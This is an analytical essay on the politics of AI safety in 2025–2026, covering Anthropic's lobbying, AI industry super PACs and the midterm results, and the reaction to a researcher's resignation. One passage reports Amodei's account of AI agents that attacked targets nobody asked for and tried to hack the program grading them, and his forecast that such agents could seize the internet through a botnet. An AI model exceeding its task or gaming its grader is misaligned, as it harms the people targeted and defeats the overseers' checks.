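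Anthropic promised to revise the bill. A company might ask for a high bar for blocking its models, inspectors it paid itself and fewer state laws because it wanted to capture its regulator, or because it sincerely wanted a law and was trying to get a bill through a Congress that had passed nothing. No one can tell which from the text alone, but legislators don't need to know. They can raise the computing threshold, have the government pay the inspectors, and see whether Anthropic still supports the bill.

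### Alexander's defence, and its limits

Two days before Sacks attacked the draft, Alexander published *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He rejected as "clearly false" three theories: that AI companies warn of disaster to advertise their products, to distract people from present harms, or to capture regulators.

The evidence that the fear is sincere is very good. Surveys find the same fear among academics who have no company to promote. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to start a research non-profit, later put the chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level at about 50%. Amodei was worried years before he had anything to sell. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed to OpenAI's executives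 a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

The claim that Anthropic's leaders invented the danger is false. They are unlikely to have spent the years from 2013 to 2021 pretending to be afraid, in private conversations and engineering posts, on the chance of one day founding a company that might profit from it.

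Alexander also argues that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". He has a point, because fear can hurt the company that spreads it. In June 2026 the government temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's own models on security grounds. But Anthropic's annual revenue rate grew from $7 billion to $65 billion in the ten months after Sacks's post, so the warnings evidently didn't frighten many customers away. They may not have attracted many either, since part of the growth came from demand for its coding tools, which companies buy to write code.

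But regulatory capture doesn't require anybody to lie. A dentist who sincerely believes that only dentists should whiten teeth will also earn more if the law bars everyone else from doing it. Alexander's history shows that Amodei believed in the danger long before he had a company, but not that his present remedies are free of self-interest, because some of them came later. In 2017 he wanted the labs to cooperate. Four years later he helped start a competitor, and he now argues that the world is safer if a careful company stays at the frontier. He may be right, but as the head of such a company he also has a reason to want to believe it.

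Even cooperation could benefit the leading companies commercially. If they agreed to slow down together, each could spend less on development without falling behind the others, which is why competition authorities dislike such agreements in other industries. Amodei answers that his preferred version would slow only the best models and let everyone else catch up. The leaders would lose some of their advantage under that agreement, and regulators could make the condition part of it.

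Anthropic also invites doubt because it sells technology it calls dangerous. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called for the industry to slow down in September 2026, and that Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI could do so without asking for anything in return. Sacks would rather hold AI companies liable for faulty products than set up a system of approvals. Legum (2026), writing from the left in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models.

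Anthropic's defenders say that if it alone stopped, less careful companies would take the lead. Vitalik Buterin, who has given large sums to AI safety work, doesn't accept this. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he disputes a later essay in which Alexander argued against quitting AI companies in protest. Alexander wanted to keep open a plan in which careful companies build very powerful AI as fast as they can and then use their lead to make it safe. Buterin compared this with an openly domineering plan from a technology entrepreneur and concluded that, in practice, the two were "basically the exact same thing", because both rely on trusting the good people to get there first. He wrote that anyone who hears a company say its product may soon be able to destroy the world, and sees the company building it as fast as it can, will naturally wonder whether the company is a "death cult".

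Buterin's criticism is more damaging than Sacks's because Buterin takes Anthropic at its word. But it doesn't reduce the danger, and if anything it is a reason to want rules written by someone other than Anthropic.

In a related libertarian argument, Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) contends that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI more secretive and concentrate it in fewer companies. If that is right, sincere advocates could do as much harm as cynical ones, and proving their sincerity would not answer the criticism.

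### "Woke AI" and the Pentagon

In October 2025 Sacks also accused Anthropic of trying to bring in "woke AI" through laws in Democratic states. Trump had signed an order that July called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which required agencies to buy only models that were truthful and politically neutral.

Amodei replied by citing a study from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Anthropic's main model less biased than those of most other major developers, and a Stanford study in which people rated many rival models as more slanted. He conceded that no model is perfectly balanced and that anyone can pick out answers that make a model look partisan. 404 Media summed up his statement as a promise to the Trump administration that Anthropic's AI is not woke. The studies are better evidence than Sacks offered for singling Claude out, but they don't prove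 that it is neutral, since one of them measured only how users saw it.

In 2026 the word "woke" took on a different meaning in attacks on Anthropic, referring to the limits the company set on military use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that select and attack targets without human control. In late February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and called it a "radical left, woke company". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that might let a foreign enemy sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking publicly about the dispute.

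The two sides disagreed over who decides how the military may use a model it buys, not over political bias in Claude's answers, the subject of the studies Amodei had cited. People of any political leaning could reasonably object to a supplier's veto or to mass surveillance. The president called Anthropic "woke" after it refused, which made a contract dispute look like part of a familiar political fight. Hostility to Anthropic may still have affected the outcome. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours and said it included similar limits, although the terms were not identical.

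### OpenAI's subpoenas

Like Sacks, OpenAI looked for rich backers behind the critics. On 10 October 2025, three days before Clark's essay, Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode is a small non-profit that had campaigned for SB 53. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode. It asked for their communications about Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and it also asked Encode for communications about SB 53.

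OpenAI's Jason Kwon explained the subpoenas publicly. Musk was suing to stop OpenAI from becoming a more conventional company. Encode had filed a brief supporting his side, and other groups had criticised the change at about the same time. Kwon said this raised questions about who was funding the groups and whether they were coordinating. Calvin denied that Musk had funded Encode.

Kwon's explanation justifies part of the request. If Musk had secretly paid a group to file a brief in his own lawsuit, the court would have wanted to know. But the explanation doesn't show why OpenAI needed a non-profit's messages about a state safety bill, or why it pursued groups that had filed nothing in the case. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

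When OpenAI subpoenaed seven small organisations, it was at least asking for evidence, which Sacks did not do in his posts. But the recipient of a subpoena has to hire lawyers whether or not the suspicion is correct. Some of these organisations could hardly afford to prove OpenAI wrong, whereas OpenAI could easily afford the mistake.

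## Leading the Future and the use of election money, 2025 to 2026

In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, joined a16z in launching Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. This was two months before Nathan Calvin described his subpoena from OpenAI. The network promised $100 million to help politicians who favour light regulation of AI and to defeat those who don't. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had endorsed Trump a year earlier, but the network said it would support candidates of both parties.

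Leading the Future's two leaders come from opposite parties. Josh Vlasto worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, and Zac Moffatt ran Mitt Romney's digital campaign. They said they were facing "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon*). David Sacks made a similar claim in November 2025, blaming the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. AI risk advocates had rich donors in August 2025, but no comparable network of super PACs. Their allies founded one a few months later, in response to Leading the Future.

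### The crypto industry's example

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Fairshake also gets money from a16z, and Vlasto is a spokesman for it. In 2024, crypto groups spent $40.1 million on the Ohio Senate race. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who distrusted crypto, lost his seat, and Fairshake took credit for his defeat. Congress later passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, digital coins tied to an ordinary currency.

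The method combines a few very expensive attacks with many small gifts. The attacks give other politicians a reason to be afraid, while the gifts go to candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards friends of the industry and raises the group's success rate. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy. Fairshake claimed that 91% of its candidates won in 2024 and offered this as evidence of what voters wanted.

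### The network and its donors

Leading the Future passes much of the money it collects to two other super PACs. Think Big spends on Democratic candidates, and American Mission spends on Republicans. A fourth super PAC, Building the Future, began running advertisements in October 2026 for candidates who support data centres. The network also has a non-profit arm, Build American AI, which campaigns on issues and doesn't have to name its donors.

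Four people supplied nearly all the money the super PACs have reported. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Ron Conway gave $500,000, a company owned by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, gave $250,000, and the AI company Perplexity gave $100,000.

These donors have obvious interests. a16z owns shares in AI start-ups, and OpenAI has to comply with any law on advanced models. They also wanted a national law that would override state laws on AI, which the investors had failed to get from Congress in 2025.

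The network spent $37.6 million on particular candidates. Half supported Republicans, 28% supported Democrats, and the remaining 22% paid for attacks on one Democrat, Alex Bores. The network spent nothing against any Republican. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that one donor, Brockman, later withdrew a further $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. It also reports that another donor, Conway, a Democrat, regretted giving at all, according to an aide.

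### What happened to the $125 million

In January 2026, Leading the Future announced that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its election filing, published the same week, listed $50.3 million. NOTUS explained that the larger figure covered the whole network, including its non-profits. Super PACs must report their donations to the Federal Election Commission, but non-profits only have to tell the tax authorities once a year how much they raised. Outsiders therefore can't check the difference of about $75 million.

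Some of that difference was probably money that donors had promised but not yet paid. By mid-April the announced total had risen by about $15 million, to more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But Andreessen and Horowitz alone had paid in $25 million between January and March, so if the first total had counted only money already received, the second should have been at least $150 million.

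| Sum | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $100 million | The fund promised at the launch, August 2025 |
| $125 million | What the group said the whole network had raised by the end of 2025 |
| $51 million | What its super PACs reported raising in 2025 |
| More than $140 million | What the group said the network had raised by April 2026 |
| $76 million | What its super PACs had reported raising by the end of September 2026 |
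| $38 million | What they spent for and against candidates for Congress |
| Just over $20 million | What they had left after the election |

Citation Needed's tracker now puts the amount raised at $80.8 million, but this seems to double-count a $5 million transfer from Leading the Future to Think Big. The site's *Networks* page gave the total as $75.8 million in July, and Leading the Future reported no new donations in the following three months.

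The last three sums in the table leave about $18 million unexplained. At least $5 million of it went to Build American AI and $3 million to a committee for state elections in Florida. Much of the rest presumably went to staff and consultants. The network therefore spent less than a third of the $125 million on the congressional races it was known for.

It is also hard to find out who made the advertisements. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on money in politics, complained to the election commission that Think Big and American Mission had sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware companies. Both companies registered on the same day and list mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The center argues that this hides who really receives the money,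 which the law requires super PACs to disclose.

### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former computer engineer, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for the 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. He had led the effort to pass the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI.

The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. It required developers of the most expensive models to write and publish safety plans and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing the bill that December, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken it and bring it closer to California's SB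 53. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million.

Leading the Future says it supports the final law. It opposed Bores largely because he had wanted the stricter version, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). This position is coherent, since what a legislator tried to pass in Albany is good evidence of what he would try to pass in Washington. But the network spent more on defeating Bores, a sponsor of the law it accepts, than on any other candidate.

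The AI groups' advertisements in the early primaries mostly left out AI and focused on immigration, Trump and health care, according to Particle News. Think Big attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, whose software immigration agents use. Bores left the company during Trump's first term and said he did so because of that work. Meanwhile, Palantir co-founder Lonsdale was giving money to the network's Republican arm.

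Leading the Future had a practical reason to avoid talking about AI, since an advertisement saying that Bores had regulated AI companies would probably have won him votes in Manhattan. But when a super PAC that exists to influence AI policy talks about immigration instead, it gives voters no argument about AI to weigh.

Bores made the attack a theme of his campaign. He warned that the spending would frighten other legislators out of regulating AI, and he told NOTUS that the people behind it wanted "unbridled control over the American workforce". He became nationally known as an underdog facing heavy spending by technology interests. Then another wing of Silicon Valley "rode to Bores' rescue", according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

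Think Big spent $8.16 million against Bores, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Estimates vary for the rival network, Public First, which supported him. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) puts its spending at about $15 million. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) counts $21.3 million from the two networks together, which would leave about $13 million for Public First. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million to support Bores. Even by the lower estimate, Bores's supporters outspent Think Big by more than three to two.

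Bores, Leading the Future's main target, lost on 23 June, but the winner, fellow assemblyman Micah Lasher, agrees with him about AI. Bores finished second. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. He supports a moratorium on building data centres and has since called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Calvin, of Encode, argued that the attack had backfired. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). That may be true, but at least $13 million of friendly advertising would also make a candidate better known. Leading the Future had not celebrated, which Calvin took as a sign that it knew it was not responsible for the result. Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who want a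 national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

Bores's fear that the spending would deter other politicians is harder to test. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, ran for the state Senate as an open critic of AI super PACs after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he won. But nobody can count the legislators who considered writing a bill and decided against it because of the $8 million.

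### Public First and Anthropic's $40 million

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First, the network that opposes Leading the Future and has almost the same structure. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and a third super PAC, also called Public First, supports both. All three have ties to Public First Action, a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors.

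Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In its February announcement, the company said it wanted the group to support transparency rules for the most powerful models, limits on exporting AI chips, and targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. It opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed something stronger. It wrote that these policies were not for its own benefit, since good rules would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours". But, as with SB 53, a company can accept more scrutiny and still gain an advantage over its rivals.

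In July Anthropic (2026) stressed that nobody may use either donation to influence an election. The condition matters less than it appears to, because a restricted donation can free other money for elections. Suppose a non-profit has $20 million from ordinary donors and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. The non-profit can now pay for all its education work with the company's money and spend all of its original $20 million on elections, which doubles its election budget without breaking the company's condition.

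It is less clear who else funds Public First Action. The group said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Only $20 million of that came from Anthropic, and outsiders can't verify the total, just as they can't verify Leading the Future's $125 million. By the end of September, Jobs and Democracy and Defending Our Values had raised about $29 million, about $23 million of it from Public First Action, according to filings collected in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and its page on *Defending Our Values PAC*. Voters therefore can't learn who originally gave roughly 80% of the two groups' money.

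By this measure, Leading the Future's super PACs are more open than Public First, because anyone can look up the four people who paid for them. The comparison is embarrassing for Public First, which asks AI companies to be transparent. The criticism has also come from its own side, in Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

The known donors to the Public First super PAC include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave $100,000 to each of the two party arms. Donors like Leike may give because they fear the technology, but those who own shares in an AI company also have a financial stake in how the government regulates AI.

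The two networks' policies are closer than their advertisements suggest. Both say they want safeguards, especially for children. They disagree mainly about state laws, though Carson told CNBC that overriding them would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Congress passed a comprehensive law. Leading the Future wants a lighter national law.

### Groups that oppose the industry itself

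Two smaller groups, which appeared in 2026, campaign against the political power of AI companies. Gage (2026) calls them AI populists in *The AI factions*. Guardrails Alliance gets its money from technology workers and from unions of teachers and professors, and says it wants to "make AI money politically toxic". Tomorrow Together, which Rob Flaherty of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead, announced $4 million in spending in October 2026.

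These groups have interests too. Unions want to protect their members' jobs, and Democratic strategists want Democrats to win. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets were Republicans. Guardrails Alliance was a little less partisan, since one of its five targets in November was a Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles.

On the other side, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future supported Republican Senate candidates. One of its advertisements in Kansas promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit", according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Unlike most of the advertising, this one mentioned AI, and it gave voters a reason to dislike regulation by linking it to two politicians whom Kansas Republicans already disliked. Meta put at least $65 million into its own political groups,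 Particle News reported.

*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that AI groups of every kind had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats by election day. Leading the Future spent a little under half of that. Its opponents roughly matched its spending, although its critics had expected it to far outspend everyone else.

### Innovation Council Action

Innovation Council Action, which Sacks backed, announced plans to spend $100 million. It intended to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help and whom to oppose. This approach is more partisan than Leading the Future's, because Democrats who want light regulation could get Think Big's support, but few would want a high score for supporting Trump's agenda.

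The group is a non-profit, so it doesn't have to name its donors, and outsiders can't tell whether they are AI companies, investors or Trump supporters with no stake in AI. It may spend money on elections as long as that isn't most of what it does. Any direct spending on federal elections would leave a public record, and Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found none in mid-2026. It found mostly online video and social media, including a clip praising American AI companies. The group was also posting on X that September, when a researcher's resignation from Anthropic set off another dispute. Announcing $100 million costs almost nothing and can make politicians cautious even if most of the money never appears.

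### The November 2026 results

The AI networks spent most of their money in the primaries. By 29 October, Sledge found, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to closely contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. These were the races where AI money was largest or where the groups took opposite sides:

| Race | AI money | Result |
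|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost to Annie Andrews (D) |
| California 11th district | Public First, at least $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener (D) | Wiener won |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); Larsen's group, $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Rutinel won |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, about $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Lost to Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
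| Alabama 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Lost to Shomari Figures (D) |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Lost to Troy Jackson (D) |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her | Lost to Don Davis (D) |
| Montana 1st district | Leading the Future, $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R), whom Guardrails Alliance opposed | Flint lost |
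| Florida 25th district | Leading the Future, $310,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First supported Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future's biggest loss was in South Carolina. Early estimates of its spending there ranged from $3.2 million to $4.8 million because late payments had not yet appeared in the filings. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Much like "doomer", the nickname reduced an opponent to one unpopular thing.

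Wiener won the San Francisco seat of Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed his bill SB 1047. El-Sayed won Michigan's Senate race after calling for a ban on superintelligent AI during his campaign.

### Did the money change anything?

The results are weak evidence about the effect of campaign spending, because Democrats had an excellent year, flipping more than 40 House seats. In *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections*, Zimmermann (2026) read the outcome as a rejection of Trump's agenda, which the Iran war and rising costs had made harder to defend. The three candidates backed by Leading the Future who lost close races in November were all Republicans. They might well have lost whether it had spent nothing or twice as much.

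Public First's network supported candidates in both parties, which allows a rough comparison of party and money. Of the nine candidates Gage lists, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. The same donors wanted the same policies from both groups, so a candidate's party predicted the result far better than Public First's support did.

Brown's Senate races in Ohio also suggest that Fairshake's money did less in 2024 than it claimed. Crypto groups spent $40.1 million on his 2024 race, which he lost, and $64 million to keep him out of the Senate in 2026, when he won. He faced a different opponent in 2026, but the national mood had also changed since 2024, when it favoured Republicans. If Fairshake did overstate its effect, Leading the Future modelled itself on a success that was partly luck.

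Win rates hide this because the groups choose so many safe seats. Fairshake's spokesman said its candidates had won 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92%. White separated the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake had won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. A group that backed 74 near-certain winners and had an even chance in 18 other races would expect to win about 83 of 92, or 90%, even if its spending had no effect on voters.

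Leading the Future's early record looked just as good. By the end of June, 25 of the 28 candidates it had supported had won their primaries, and only one had lost. But it has also supported politicians who disagree with it. According to Hashim and Irwin, it spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. That spending may earn some goodwill, but Moran's re-election wouldn't show that voters want light regulation.

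The same caution applies to the industry's critics. The two populist groups opposed ten candidates in the general election, and all ten lost, including Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups targeted. But almost all were Republicans running in a Democratic wave, and Gage warns that "the money and the wave are hard to separate". The wave doesn't explain why Gomez, the Democrat, lost, though one race can't establish much.

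Even if the advertisements did move votes, many of them were about subjects other than AI. If a message about health care helps a candidate win, that is evidence that voters care about health care. The 41 local ballot measures on data centres are better evidence of how popular the industry is, because people were voting on its projects directly, and they went against the industry in 40 of them. But people can vote against a data centre because of its noise or its effect on their electricity bills, without believing that AI could kill anyone or even that the government should test it.

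White argues that much of the crypto groups' influence in Congress comes from members' fear of them. A senator who believes that $10 million in advertisements will end her career may vote as the donors wish, even if the advertisements would have changed little. This influence depends on the donors' reputation, so the defeats of 2026 could weaken it even though they prove little about the advertisements' effect.

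### How each side read the outcome

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Carson said, "We showed our might", though four Republicans his network had supported lost. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also thought anger about data centres had helped Democrats and the groups pushing for faster AI development had struggled to win races with their money.

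Leading the Future replied that it had always planned for more than one election, and that "2028 will show who actually cares". It has more than $20 million to start with. Hashim and Irwin expect it to return with a more partisan plan. They think it misjudged an electorate that wanted AI regulation, and that no amount of money could have overcome that.

Some of the people closest to the network had lost confidence before votes were counted in November. Sam Altman, whose company's president was one of the network's largest donors, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

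## The reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, eight weeks before the midterm elections, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the AI industry. Six days later, President Trump called fear of AI a hoax.

### What Coxon wrote and how far it spread

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake. He thought researchers saw the hazards but carried on because a competitor would move faster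 if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone.

Coxon also wrote that AI developers sincerely believe their technology may kill everyone by the end of the decade, adding, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

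Calling Coxon a "whistleblower" is misleading, because he revealed no misconduct. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would start skipping steps. He also thought his colleagues' fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped them justify pressing ahead.

More senior people had given similar warnings to far smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the figures, to which later counts can be added:

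| Resignation | Views on X |
|---|---|
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million in two days |
| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | 115 million by the next day, 173 million by 25 September |

Views can overstate the number of readers, since X can count the same person more than once, but the difference is still very large. Lichtenberg offers two explanations. The first is that Coxon was addressing people who already distrusted the industry, since most Americans had turned against new data centres earlier in 2026. The second is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it.

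A simple example illustrates a related idea, the information cascade. Suppose a warning is as likely to be true as false, and each person has a private hint that is right two times in three. The first two people endorse the warning because their hints suggest it is true, which makes it 80% likely to be true. The third person's hint suggests it is false, but two hints outweigh one, so she endorses it too. So does everyone after her, whatever their own hints. After a million endorsements, the warning is still only 80% likely to be true, because only the first two added any information.

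Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right, as Lichtenberg acknowledges, or that he was wrong, because a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

### What his colleagues confirmed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the search for one was not clearly on track. Two other safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

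These colleagues were in a good position to confirm Coxon's claim about what people inside the labs believe. Further evidence came from an open letter in July, in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and co-founders of Anthropic. The day before Coxon resigned, Pachocki warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

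Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan is also good evidence. He would know, and his employer, which was preparing to go public, had little to gain from the admission. His 10% figure is much weaker evidence, because it is a personal estimate that nobody can check. Many safety researchers also come from the same circles and have read the same arguments, so when three or four of them agree, their views are less independent than they seem.

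Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the attempt to block state AI laws, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont was already promoting a bill to bar AI models that surpass human abilities.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On Saturday 12 September, Coxon's former chief executive called for the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He feared that safety research could not keep up.

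He was also alarmed by the July attack on Hugging Face. In his account, OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Yann LeCun disagrees, and says the agents did what OpenAI had asked. The attack did little damage, but Amodei thought that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults might take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

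In 2023 Marc Andreessen asked how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. Amodei's forecast is one answer, and by September 2027 people will be able to compare it with what AI agents can do. But Amodei wrote only that such a group "could" be capable of this, so he could still defend the forecast if nothing happens.

His plan had three parts and did not involve halting the training of new models. First, every leading developer would give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the same kind of access as employees so that they could check whether the company was keeping its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, for which they would need the government's help because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an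 understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei said a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. He wrote that studying their dangers then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The case for a slowdown depends on his belief that researchers could now use an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly.

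Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but objected that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning it. Anthropic was preparing to go public and had just made a profit for two consecutive quarters. If every company slows down by the same amount, the leader stays in front. Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei's fear was genuine, but did not want the industry to police itself.

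Anthropic's own commitment was also narrower than the essay's title. The company promised to admit evaluators at once, whatever its rivals did, but did not promise to slow down alone. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal power to require a bank to change course. METR could report its findings, but it could not require Anthropic to act on them unless a government gave it that power.

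In November he returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for legislation. He objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, since developers and governments can change the odds. Hubinger's 10% isn't fixed either, because people might still act on the forecast.

### "Psyop" and "hoax"

In the week of Coxon's resignation, David Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, connected with the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). The suspicion had some basis, since an election was close, the warnings came in quick succession, and companies that keep their models private would gain if frightened legislators restricted open ones. But the Hugging Face attack had given many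 people a reason to speak up at about the same time, whether or not they had talked to one another.

On Sunday 13 September, during a visit to Ireland, Trump called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force. The next day he published six posts on Truth Social. He wrote "I am the Hoax Buster" and dismissed as a hoax the claims that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World" and that robots would march into American cities. He called it wilder than "the RUSSIA, RUSSIA, RUSSIA HOAX, or the Global Warming Scam". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), an AFP report, says that he also called opponents of AI and data centres "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". Stocks had been falling as the alarm spread.

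That same Monday, Jensen Huang of Nvidia took a call from Trump on stage during an interview at the *All-In* podcast's conference in Los Angeles. On speakerphone, Trump told thousands of investors, founders and executives that fear of an AI takeover was a hoax and that "the robots will not be taking over". Nvidia sells most of the chips developers use to train AI, so it stood to lose a great deal from a slowdown.

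Johnston records that around this time the White House also reposted a Pentagon account's declaration that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". The slogan presents effective altruism as un-American, though the movement's largest donor, Dustin Moskovitz, is an American. The slogan contains no claim about what AI will or won't do.

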